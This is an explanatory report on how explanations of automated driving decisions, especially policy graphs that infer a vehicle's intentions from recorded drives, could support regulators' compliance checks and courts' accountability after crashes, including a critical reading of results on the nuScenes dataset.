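# Explanations of autonomous vehicle decisions as a tool for legal compliance checks and accountability after incidents

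## What do regulators and courts need to know about a driving decision?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere without a human driver. It uses the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. Robotaxis such as Waymo's are Level 4, meaning they need no human driver within a limited service area.

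A police officer or a lawyer can ask a human driver why they broke a traffic rule or injured someone, but a robotaxi has no driver to question. Researchers in law and computer science have proposed using an explanation of the vehicle's decision instead. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. They also note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons for their own decisions afterwards, so a human driver's answer does not set a very high standard.

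### How an ADS turns sensor data into motion

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module compares the data with a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a safe and comfortable path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

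Suppose a driverless car approaches an all-way stop, slows to 5 mph without stopping, enters the junction and hits a cyclist coming from the right. If the car has a modular design, an engineer can open the driving log, a record of what the vehicle sensed, predicted, planned and did, and look for the component that failed. The map may have lacked a stop sign at that corner, perception may have mistaken the cyclist for part of a hedge, prediction may have had the cyclist braking, or planning may have given too much weight to a smooth ride. Each of these is a different fault, possibly with a different supplier responsible. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint the malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the modular design. But the modules often contain neural networks, so the log might show that perception gave the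 cyclist a low score without showing why.

End-to-end training makes the separate steps of a driving decision harder to distinguish. In its purest form, a single neural network takes in camera images and puts out steering and acceleration, and training adjusts the whole network at once. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. In a common training method they describe, the network first copies competent human drivers. It then practises on rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated, and is rewarded for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Engineers don't have to write a rule for stop signs. If the human drivers in the training data tended to roll through them, the network may have learned to do the same, and this would not be visible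 in the code.

Systems differ in how much of the chain they keep. Some methods leave out the perception and prediction steps, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), while others keep tasks such as object detection as extra training tasks for the network. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many such systems keep a good deal of learned structure and train all of it towards the final driving behaviour.

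Waymo's cars are an intermediate case. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts learn together and pass each other embeddings (long lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning). The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned path. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. An investigator can read the structured outputs, but the embeddings carry information alongside them. A cyclist on the list of objects is therefore good evidence that the system registered the cyclist, but much weaker evidence that the planned path took the cyclist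 into account.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Richard Mulgan. A person is accountable when an authority can call them to account for their actions and they owe it an explanation. Responsibility is looser and means having had a part in making sure that something went right. Several parties, such as a sensor supplier, a software developer and a fleet operator, can share responsibility, but on Mulgan's view they cannot share accountability. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

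These do not always occur together. The company behind the stop-sign crash may have to account for it to a regulator but owe the cyclist nothing, or it may owe compensation even though nobody there was careless. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) relays two terms for problems that arise when a machine takes over the decisions. A responsibility gap exists when nobody can settle whether the human or the system was responsible for the accident, and a liability gap exists when it is unclear who should compensate the injured.

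Under California's new rules, a company must answer for a driverless car's apparent traffic violations. Omeiza and colleagues write of the vehicle itself being called to give an account, which is a convenient way to describe software that generates explanations, but a car cannot pay damages or hold a permit. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an apparent violation by a driverless car may issue a notice to the manufacturer, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department then investigates, decides what the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it cannot fix the problem.

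A notice of this kind starts from one event, but the regulator mostly cares whether the same software rolls through stop signs all over the city. Finding out takes a compliance check, which tests whether driving behaviour meets a traffic rule or safety standard over many drives. Assigning accountability for one incident is a different job. *Explainability*, by Omeiza and Kunze, quotes a recommendation that Britain's National Physical Laboratory made with that job in mind. It says that automated decision-making systems should be open to interrogation after an incident, with key data stored from before, during and after it.

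Regulators and courts need different things from an explanation. Suppose a method correctly explains a car's behaviour on 95 drives out of 100. That is probably good enough for a regulator counting incomplete stops and sorting them by cause. It may be close to useless to a court, which has one drive to consider and no way of knowing whether the method explained that drive correctly. Drives that end in a crash are also unusual, and a method tuned on ordinary drives is most likely to fail on unusual ones.

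### Three explanations of one crash

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines the different modes in which people explain behaviour, and these definitions fit driving well.

A mechanistic explanation has the form "x happened because y happened". For the stop-sign crash, it might be that the car entered the junction without stopping because its perception system detected no cyclist and its planner allows slow rolling when the way looks clear.

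An intent-based explanation, which Gyevnar and colleagues call teleological, gives the goal of an action. For example, the car kept rolling to get through the junction without jolting its passengers. The goal may come from the engineers' design documents, or an analyst may infer it from behaviour, for instance with a policy graph, which maps observed driving states and the actions that link them.

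A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened had some fact been different, and what it shows depends on which fact is changed. "Had perception registered the cyclist, the car would have stopped" changes an input and isolates a cause of the decision. "Had the car stopped, the passengers would have felt a jolt" changes the action and suggests the decision's purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues illustrate this contrast between cause and purpose with a car that stops for pedestrians. "Had the car stopped, it would not have hit the cyclist" also changes the action. It doesn't explain the reasons for the decision, but a court needs it because it connects the decision to the harm.

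The example resembles a real case. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature to some drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving software, which a human had to supervise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, lists seven conditions for the feature to operate. The driver had to have enabled it, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at under 5.6 mph. The system had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no collisions, but after meeting the regulator twice in January 2022 it recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the feature.

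This is about as good as a mechanistic explanation gets, and it was enough for a recall. Tesla didn't explain in the form why it wanted the feature. But the company's own account of its design proves that the rolling was deliberate, so nobody has to infer this from how the cars drove. No engineer could produce such a list for a single network that learned to drive from examples, so inferred intentions start to look attractive for those systems.

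Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 participants explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 driving scenarios and 382 others rate the explanations. Raters judged intent-based explanations significantly better than counterfactual ones, and the best predictor of an explanation's perceived quality was how purposeful it seemed. Participants were just as likely to mention mental states when they thought the driver was a machine. Earlier studies had found an advantage for counterfactual explanations, but with much simpler systems, such as an algorithm that decides whether someone is over the drink-drive limit. Jurors would probably find an intent-based explanation easy to follow, but they would probably also find it just as convincing if it were wrong.

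The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that the law needs to know the goal behind a driving decision, just as understanding why a person acted is essential for assigning responsibility and degrees of culpability. Doshi-Velez and colleagues set a more modest standard. They say a legally useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions. The first question requires a mechanistic explanation and the second a counterfactual one. None of these questions is directly about the goal, although a goal could count as a main factor.

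### What lawyers need from an explanation

*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by a law scholar and two computer scientists (Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger), is the most direct treatment of the legal side. It is a research agenda organised by why, when and what to explain. It derives lawyers' needs from the elements of a claim for damages and does not test any explanation on a court.

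Why: a court has to verify what happened, what caused it and who was responsible.

Regulators and courts mostly need explanations after the event, in terms that a non-expert can follow. But courts may also need what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, which are evidence of what the company told users before and during the drive, and what it told certifiers and regulators. This evidence is easy to overlook because analyzing the car's software won't reveal it. If the company had assured a certifier that its cars always come to a full stop, that assurance could matter more in court than anything in the driving log. With Tesla's rolling stop, a lawyer would want to see the wording on the settings screen where drivers turned the feature on.

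The explanation needed depends on whom the cyclist sues. If the cyclist sues the producer, they need facts that prove a defect: a failed sensor, faulty hardware, or a system with too little design work or training for the junction in question. The fleet's overall failure rate may also matter. If the cyclist sues a user who was supposed to be supervising, the court needs to know when the user could rely on the system, what information the user had, and whether the user could override it.

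Buiten and colleagues think current counterfactual techniques do not separate causation from correlation well enough, and that a court can sometimes attribute liability without knowing in detail what happened inside the machine. They are firmer about producers, who should not be able to plead ignorance because their system uses artificial intelligence. Producers should have to explain how they dealt with the system's unpredictability.

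Three legal ideas run through all this.

Negligence is carelessness that breaches a duty to others and injures them. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, gives the example of a motorist who causes a fatal collision by looking at a phone. A negligence claim against a manufacturer depends on whether the company took reasonable care in design, manufacture and warnings. What counts as reasonable care depends in part on whether the company should have foreseen the harm.

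The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, including software. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that under this kind of strict liability, the defendant's reasons for a decision are irrelevant.

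Causation links the breach or defect to the injury. In US negligence law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019), the injured person must prove that the injury would not have occurred but for the breach, and also that the breach was its proximate cause, roughly a cause close enough for the law to count. This can be hard to prove in the stop-sign crash, because if the car's perception system never detected the cyclist, the car might have made a full stop, pulled away and hit the cyclist anyway.

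### Who would ask what about the stop-sign crash

A regulator would first ask whether the car failed to stop where the law required it. It would then ask how many other cars run the same software, how often they roll through stop signs, and under what conditions. It would also ask whether the company designed this behaviour or the network learned it, whether the proposed fix will remove it, and whether any of this contradicts what the company declared when it applied for its permit.

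A safety investigator wants to prevent the next crash, an aim Britain has written into law. Under section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which was not in force when the Act was passed, establishing blame or liability is not part of an inspector's purpose. The inspector would ask whether the system ever detected the cyclist and, if so, at what point it lost track of them. They would also ask whether a full stop would have given the system time to see the cyclist, and whether a hedge, low sun or an outdated map played a part. Finally, they would ask what change to the software, the sensors or the junction would have avoided the collision, and whether that change would create new dangers elsewhere.

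When a cyclist sues a company because its autonomous car rolled through a stop sign and injured them, the judge has to decide whether the car was less safe than people were entitled to expect, or whether the company failed to take reasonable care. The judge also needs to know whether the company should have foreseen that a car that rolls through stop signs would eventually meet a cyclist it had not detected, whether the cyclist would have escaped injury if the car had stopped, and what the company had told its passengers and certifiers. If the company offers an explanation of the car's goal, the judge needs to know who produced the explanation, how they produced it, and whether the cyclist's lawyers can get the data to check it.

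## How can a car's intentions be inferred from its behaviour?

When a car is driven by a network that learned from examples, or a company won't share its design files, an investigator may have little more than a record of what the car did. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya have developed a method, called the policy graph, for inferring the car's goals from such a record. They based it on a psychological theory of how people explain one another's behaviour.

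### Reasons and causes

The theory, from the psychologist Bertram Malle, holds that people explain an act differently depending on whether they think it was intentional. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), give the example of Anne, who wants to do well in a test. If she studied all night because she wanted to do well, that wish was her reason, since she had it in mind and chose to study because of it. If the same wish made her nervous, it was only a cause, since she didn't decide to be nervous.

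Explaining an action by giving a reason assumes that the person who acted was aware of that reason, and that the action made sense given what they wanted and believed. For example, it makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room if she didn't know that he had helped.

People sometimes explain a deliberate act without giving the person's reason for it. Someone might say "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy", but Kim did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote." Malle and his co-authors call this a causal history of reasons, the background from which the person's reasons came. "The car rolled through the stop sign because the drivers in its training data did" is much closer to this kind of explanation than to a reason.

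*Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) lists five conditions for judging an act intentional. The person wanted an outcome, believed the act would lead to it, intended to perform the act, had the skill to do so, and was aware of carrying out the intention while acting. Unlike a desire, an intention follows some reasoning and comes with a commitment to act. People blame someone more readily for an intentional act, but they also assign responsibility for an unintentional one if the person could have prevented the outcome and had a duty to. This second kind of responsibility closely resembles negligence, and it doesn't require establishing what the person was trying to achieve.

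It is unclear whether a car can meet the first or fifth condition, but people may want this sort of explanation anyway. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) relays an argument by de Graaf and Malle that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for humans.

### Which explanations people rate well

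Gyevnar and colleagues tested this expectation on driving, using animated clips of traffic scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Each participant who wrote explanations watched seven clips and learned where the blue car was heading. In response to four prompts, they described what the car did, why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. To compare machines with human drivers, the researchers told only half of the writers that the car was self-driving.

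Each rater saw one clip, without learning the car's destination, and judged 13 of the explanations for that clip. The researchers averaged three ratings (whether the explanation was satisfying, complete and sufficiently detailed) into one quality score.

Intent-based explanations, written for the goal prompt, and mechanistic explanations both scored higher than counterfactual ones, by an estimated 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. Asking writers for a purpose therefore did no better than asking them for causes. The stronger evidence for purpose is that explanations that seemed more purposeful scored higher, regardless of the prompt. Writers also mentioned purposes without being asked, using phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to" in 38% of the plain descriptions.

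These ratings measure how good an explanation seems. One of the best-rated explanations of the pedestrian clip, at 4.8 out of 5, was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. The clip was an animation, and the researchers did not compare any explanation with the workings of a driving system, so there was no standard for judging whether this one was accurate. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that subjective ratings can diverge from objective measures, such as whether an explanation helps someone predict the car's next move. They also warn that a company could describe a crash in terms of what the car "wanted" to draw attention away from its designers. All the participants were in the United States.

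### The argument that intent is the key to trust

Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024), in *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, argue for going further and extracting intentions from machines. They write that AI systems lack consciousness and so have no beliefs, desires or intentions, but that people understand and predict these systems better by treating them as if they did.

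Their argument starts from trust, which requires that people can predict and understand what a system does. Some systems are opaque, either because the owner keeps the decision-making policy private or because the policy is too complex to read, as with a deep neural network. An observer must then rely on behaviour alone. A list of single actions explains little, since most actions belong to a longer course of behaviour. An intention, meaning a goal that the agent has chosen and committed to, can explain those actions together in a few words. It also lets people ask follow-up questions and compare the system's goals with their own values. The driving example is a car that doesn't slow down enough in a busy area and so appears to prioritise speed over safety.

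The paper makes a reasonable case that intentions are useful. It doesn't show that they are the key to trust, because it is conceptual and has no experiment showing that people trust a system more or predict it better when they are told its intentions.

The paper also questions whether its recommendation is achievable. It describes recognising an opaque agent's intent from observation alone as an open problem, and says it is uncertain whether a solution is feasible. Most of the existing methods it reviews need access to the agent's plans, or a known and explicit decision process. The few that work from observation had succeeded only in restricted settings, such as a controlled version of the stag hunt, a simple game about cooperation.

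The 2024 paper discusses ethical guidelines and human values, but it states no traffic rule and gives no procedure for deciding whether a car broke one. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) cites it when stating that intent-based explanations give a structured way to evaluate whether a vehicle's decisions align with legal, ethical and safety standards. That claim may be right, but the 2024 paper doesn't establish it.

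Seven months after that paper, an overlapping team released a first version of its own method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024). *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The team replaced the open problem with an easier one. A human analyst proposes a goal, and the method calculates how likely the observed behaviour is to lead to it. The method does not discover unknown goals.

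### Building a policy graph

An analyst builds a policy graph from recordings of an agent's behaviour and needs no access to the agent's software. The analyst first simplifies each recorded moment into predicates, which are short statements with a few possible values.

For driving, Montese and colleagues use eleven predicates. One records whether velocity is stopped, slow, medium or high. Another records whether the area ahead has a stop sign, a yield sign, a place where a turning car must give way, or none of these. The others cover steering, lane position, progress along the lane, the next turn, crosswalks, traffic lights, pedestrians, two-wheelers and other objects. Two moments with the same values on all eleven count as the same state. The analyst also sorts the car's speed, acceleration and steering into labelled actions such as going straight, accelerating, braking and turning left.

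The choice of predicates limits what anyone can later learn from the graph. Tesla's rolling-stop feature worked only below 5.6 mph, and a graph in which every low speed is "slow" cannot represent that limit. Montese and colleagues also take their predicates from a dataset's maps and annotations, which describe what was on the road, not necessarily what the driving software detected. If the software missed a pedestrian whom the annotators marked, the graph will still have a state that includes the pedestrian. An analyst could then repeat the mistake about Anne and Ben and explain the car's behaviour by something the car never detected.

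Next comes counting. The analyst needs three kinds of probability, all of them simple frequencies:

- P(state), the share of recorded moments that the car spent in a state;
- P(action | state), how often the car took an action when in that state;
- P(next state | action, state), how often that action in that state led to a particular next state.

If the car was in the state "slow, stop sign ahead" 200 times and braked on 160 of those occasions, the probability of braking in that state is 0.8. The graph's points are states, and the links between them are actions. An investigator can trace each number back to the recorded moments, and opposing experts could repeat the count. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues rightly present this traceability as a strength.

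The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state (the Markov property). A car that creeps forward after a full stop and one that rolls through without stopping can both be in the state "slow, stop sign ahead", and the graph treats them alike unless the analyst adds a predicate for having stopped. The graph also contains no information about actions the car never took while being recorded.

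### From a proposed goal to an intention value

The analyst now proposes a goal, called a desire, which consists of a set of states and an action that fulfils the desire in those states. Montese and colleagues allow several actions. In their work, the desire to approach a stop sign covers all states in which the car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light, and either braking or stopping fulfils it. The desire to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk covers all states in which the car is moving with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the same actions fulfil it.

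Read literally, the stop-sign definition is lenient. A car that brakes to 5 mph and rolls into the junction has braked near a stop sign, so it has fulfilled the desire even though it broke the law. An analyst testing for full stops could instead require the car to be stationary at the sign. The mathematics allows this stricter definition but would not reveal that it was needed.

The intention value of a desire in a given state is the probability that the car, starting from that state, will go on to fulfil the desire. To get it, the analyst considers every sequence of states and actions that leads from the starting state to one of the desire's states. The probability of a sequence is the product, over all its steps, of

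P(action | state) × P(next state | action, state)

and the intention value is the sum, over all the sequences, of

P(sequence) × P(fulfilling action | last state of the sequence).

For example, a car in an approach state some way back from a junction might have a 0.9 probability of reaching the stop-sign zone and a 0.8 probability of braking once there. If there is only one route, the car's intention value for braking at the sign, measured from the approach state, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

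Real graphs contain loops, since a car waiting in a queue may stay in the same state for many frames. Loops make the number of possible sequences infinite, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compute the values backwards. Every state starts at zero. Each state in the desire's set then receives the probability of the fulfilling action there, which is 0.8 for the zone. The algorithm passes that value back to every state that can lead to the zone, multiplied by the probability of the step, so the approach state receives 0.72. A state further back, from which only half of the drives continue to the approach, receives 0.36.

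The algorithm stops following a path once the amount to pass back drops below a small cut-off, written ε. With ε at 0.01, it would discard a contribution of 0.009. This makes the values slightly too low but lets the calculation end. The algorithm also never passes anything back across a step that would itself fulfil the desire. Otherwise, a car that brakes twice at one sign would count twice, and the result would be an expected number of brakings instead of a probability.

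### When does a probability become an intention?

To turn a forecast of 0.72 into the statement "the car intends to brake at the sign", the analyst sets a commitment threshold, C, above 0 and no higher than 1. If the forecast is at or above C, the analyst attributes the intention to the car. If it is below C, they disregard it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the threshold as a measure of the listener's scepticism and mostly use 0.5 in their experiments.

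An intention value of 0.5 means that the car goes on to brake in half of such cases, not that there is an even chance that it had the intention. The figure's resemblance to the civil standard of proof, under which a claim must be more likely true than not, is therefore accidental.

Two metrics measure the trade-off in choosing a threshold. The attributed intention probability is the share of time the car spends in states where its intention value reaches the threshold. The expected intention probability is how often an attributed intention is fulfilled, calculated as the average intention value in those states, weighted by how often the car is in each.

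Suppose the car spends 10% of its time in approach states with a value of 0.72, 5% in stop-sign zones with a value of 0.8, and the rest in states with a value of 0.1. With C at 0.5, the analyst attributes the intention 15% of the time, and the car fulfils it in about 75% of those cases. Raising C to 0.75 leaves only the stop-sign zones, where the car fulfils the intention in 80% of cases, but the analyst can then attribute it only 5% of the time.

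The Barcelona team calls the first metric interpretability and the second reliability. The term "reliability" could mislead a court, because that metric measures how well the attributed goal predicts the car's driving. Neither metric measures faithfulness, meaning whether the goal had any part in producing the decision.

The analyst can also combine all the desires by taking the highest intention value among them in each state, which gives an overall figure for how much of the behaviour has some explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues see no drawback in adding more desires, but they concede that with a low enough threshold and enough desires, an analyst could probably explain everything, often wrongly. The overall figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the list of desires.

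### Asking what, why and how

With intention values in place, the analyst can put three questions to the graph.

"What do you intend to do in this state?" returns every desire whose value reaches the threshold.

To answer the question "Why do you take this action in this state?", the method first checks whether any desire reaches the threshold. If none does, it gives no explanation and the action counts as unintentional. Otherwise, it checks whether the action moves the car closer to fulfilling an attributed desire. It averages the intention values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts the current value. A positive result means the action is expected to help fulfil the desire. If the result is not positive, the action may still be a gamble, so the method also reports the probability that the value will rise, and by how much.

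The approaching car faces a gamble of this kind. Suppose it always drives straight on from there, but roadworks divert it away from the sign one time in ten. The average next value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, the same as its current value. Driving straight on therefore brings no expected gain, but it has a 90% chance of raising the value to 0.8.

The answer to "How do you plan to fulfil this intention?" is a path of states. The simple version always moves to the possible next state with the highest intention value until the desire is fulfilled, so it assumes that everything goes well. A second version picks each next step at random according to the observed probabilities, and reports failure if the intention value falls below the threshold on the way.

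Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this method on Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. In one state, a software cook is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The method identifies the cook's intention as serving soup, with a value of 0.505. It explains why the cook would interact with the pot by giving the expected rise in that value, 0.08. To serve the soup, the cook would scoop it up, step right, step down and hand it over.

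The value is low because the other cook is standing near the plates and often takes one, and the first cook ends up not serving in 49.5% of cases. With a threshold of 0.51, the method would have reported no intention and could not have answered the why question. A finding that depends so much on one setting would soon be discredited in cross-examination, unless the expert could show that it held over a range of thresholds.

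### Two cars with the same score

A deeper problem, also visible in the soup example, is that the cook's score depends partly on what its partner does. In another kitchen, where the cooks have to pass items over a counter, the same kind of agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions. The method attributed few intentions to it, although it may have been just as intent on cooking.

Montese (2026) explains in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that this happens because the formula multiplies the probability of the agent's choices by the probability of the environment's response. A high value may mean that the agent is determined to reach the goal, that the goal is easy to reach, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

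A second car, on a different street, reaches its stop-sign zone with probability 0.75, because roadworks divert it more often than the first car, but once there it brakes with probability 0.96. Its intention value is 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72, the same as the first car's.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the stop-sign zone | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Probability of braking once there | 0.80 | 0.96 |
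| Intention value | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Potential intention | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Failures to brake per 1,000 approaches | 180 | 30 |

The method attributes the same intention to both cars at any threshold, even though the first car fails to brake six times as often as the second. A regulator who ranked fleets by intention value would miss this difference.

Montese's proposed remedy is the potential intention, the highest intention value that the agent could attain if it chose every action with the desire in mind until it was fulfilled. The roadworks stay as they are, but both cars now always brake. The first car's potential intention is then 0.9 and the second car's is 0.75. The first car achieves 0.72 out of a possible 0.9, or 80%, while the second achieves 0.72 out of 0.75, or 96%. Comparing the two values separates the car's choices from its circumstances. (The intention quotient, a measure from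 a different line of research, also compares an agent's policy with the one most likely to bring an event about.)

The correction depends on the graph correctly attributing each probability to either the car's choices or factors outside its control. If the second car missed the zone because its own software tended to turn off early, then turning off was a choice. Its potential intention would be 1, and the car would achieve only 72% of that. The graph also has to contain the better choice. If the car never drove straight on from some state, there is no record of where that would have led. Montese describes potential intention as work in progress and reports no results for it yet.

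A plain compliance check can use a simpler measure than intentions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also give a formula for how often an agent performs the desired action when it is already in the desire's states, which gives 0.8 and 0.96 for the two cars. They call this view myopic because it contains no information about any other state, but the desire's states are the only ones a regulator needs to check whether cars brake at stop signs. Intention values become useful further from the sign, where they can show when a car's behaviour started to point towards a violation.

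### Several goals at once

Policy graphs handle each desire separately, so when one action serves two desires, they cannot show which one led to it. If a car brakes at a stop sign beside a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting, the braking fulfils both the stop-sign desire and the pedestrian desire, and the graph gives a value for each. Which desire led the car to brake could matter greatly to a court, because a car that brakes only when it detects a pedestrian endangers any pedestrian it fails to detect.

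Montese makes a related criticism, that current methods assume an agent pursues a single goal or the most probable ones from a set. In the example, a car is moving into the lane on its left when another vehicle suddenly cuts in, and the car brakes to a halt. An adequate explanation would be that the car pursued both the lane change and safety while they were compatible, and put safety first once they conflicted.

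To organise such questions, Montese uses a framework called the ladder of intentions. The executed action is at the bottom, the designer's intentions are at the top, and each level causes the one below it. One can ask why the agent chose an action, then why it was following the policy that led to that choice, then why it ranked its desires as it did. Policy graphs are meant for the question about policy. Montese's current work addresses the question about the ranking of desires, partly by using potential intention to identify the goals an agent is actively pursuing.

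The designer's intentions matter most for a company's liability, but observed driving is weak evidence of them. Engineers could program one fleet to roll through stop signs while another learned to do so from human drivers, and the two could produce identical policy graphs. Telling them apart requires design documents, training data or testimony.

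## What did inferred intentions show about compliance on recorded drives?

Montese and colleagues tested policy graphs on real drives from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. They looked for lawful goals, such as braking for a stop sign, and unlawful ones, such as ignoring it.

### A robotaxi with a human at the wheel

The company nuTonomy, later renamed Motional, made the recordings with two electric cars that carried cameras, radar and lidar. The team selected 15 hours of driving and picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes from it by hand, each 20 seconds long (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). They favoured busy junctions, construction sites, jaywalkers and other situations that might be difficult for a self-driving car. Annotators then labelled the surrounding road users in two frames per second.

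Montese and colleagues used 830 of these scenes, about 4.6 hours in total, leaving out those without public annotations or with faulty data. In the master's thesis that the experiment grew out of, *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Montese (2024) counts 33,351 frames.

The 2025 paper calls the recorded car an autonomous vehicle, but expert drivers drove the cars by hand for nuScenes, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025). There is little reason to doubt this, since Holger Caesar, who co-wrote that account with three others, was also the first author of the original dataset paper. The label is still accurate in a sense, because nuTonomy had used the same cars for a self-driving taxi trial in Singapore in 2016.

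The results therefore describe how some professional drivers behaved. They can show whether the method finds anything useful in driving data, but they are not evidence that any ADS obeys the law.

### What the percentages mean

The researchers wrote the desires by hand. The safe ones were keeping to a lane, turning, changing lanes, approaching a traffic light or stop sign, and slowing down for pedestrians (with separate versions for crosswalks and other places). The unsafe ones were accelerating at high speed with a cyclist or motorcyclist ahead, failing to brake for pedestrians, and failing to brake near a stop sign. In the thesis, "high speed" starts at 8.3 metres per second, or about 19 mph.

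With the commitment threshold at 0.5, the main results were:

| Desire | Share of time the method attributed the intention | Average chance that the car would fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire, safe or unsafe | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

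The first row shows that at least one safe desire had an intention value of 0.5 or more in 75.4% of the recorded moments. In those moments, according to the graph, the car had an average chance of 91.6% of going on to do what it supposedly intended. The crosswalk row shows that the method attributed to the car an intention to let a pedestrian cross in one in a hundred moments, and that the car would then brake or stop in 83.6% of cases.

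Montese and colleagues describe the 91.6% as certainty, which overstates what it shows. The average leaves out every state with a value below 0.5, so it could not have been below 50%. They also calculated it from a graph of the same drives, without holding some back to check whether the forecasts came true.

Lane keeping probably accounts for most of the 75.4%, since the paper reports that all other intentions were generally rare. The lane-keeping desire applies whenever the car is moving forward in its lane with no turn coming up, and going straight, accelerating or braking fulfils it. A car in that position can do little else, so a high score is almost guaranteed.

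The figures for turning need similar caution. One predicate gives the car's direction at the next junction, and in the thesis Montese filled it in from the direction the car later took, so a state labelled "will turn left" tends to lead to a left turn. The figures can still describe a drive afterwards, but they don't show that the car was committed to turning beforehand.

The safe and unsafe labels often overlap. The method attributed a safe intention to the car 75.4% of the time and an unsafe one 6.2% of the time, but it attributed at least one of the two only 75.7% of the time, so both applied 5.9% of the time (75.4 + 6.2 − 75.7). In about 95% of the moments when the method attributed an unsafe intention, it therefore attributed a safe one as well. For example, a car driving straight past a stop sign is ignoring the sign but also keeping to its lane.

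### Why "ignore stop sign" is not a violation rate

A violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of times the rule applied, which for stop signs means the number of approaches to one. The 3.2% for ignoring stop signs is instead a share of all driving time, including time spent nowhere near a stop sign. If the same drivers had spent half their time on a motorway, the figure would have roughly halved without any change in their habits. The 90.2% is an average forecast for states that had already passed the threshold, so it isn't a violation rate either.

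Another problem with the definition is that any action other than braking or stopping fulfils the desire to ignore a stop sign, even if it lasts for a single half-second frame. A law-abiding driver who coasts towards the sign for half a second before braking to a halt therefore fulfils that desire. Pulling away after the stop may fulfil it again if the stop line is still in the area that the method searches ahead of the car (12 metres long and 10 metres wide in the thesis).

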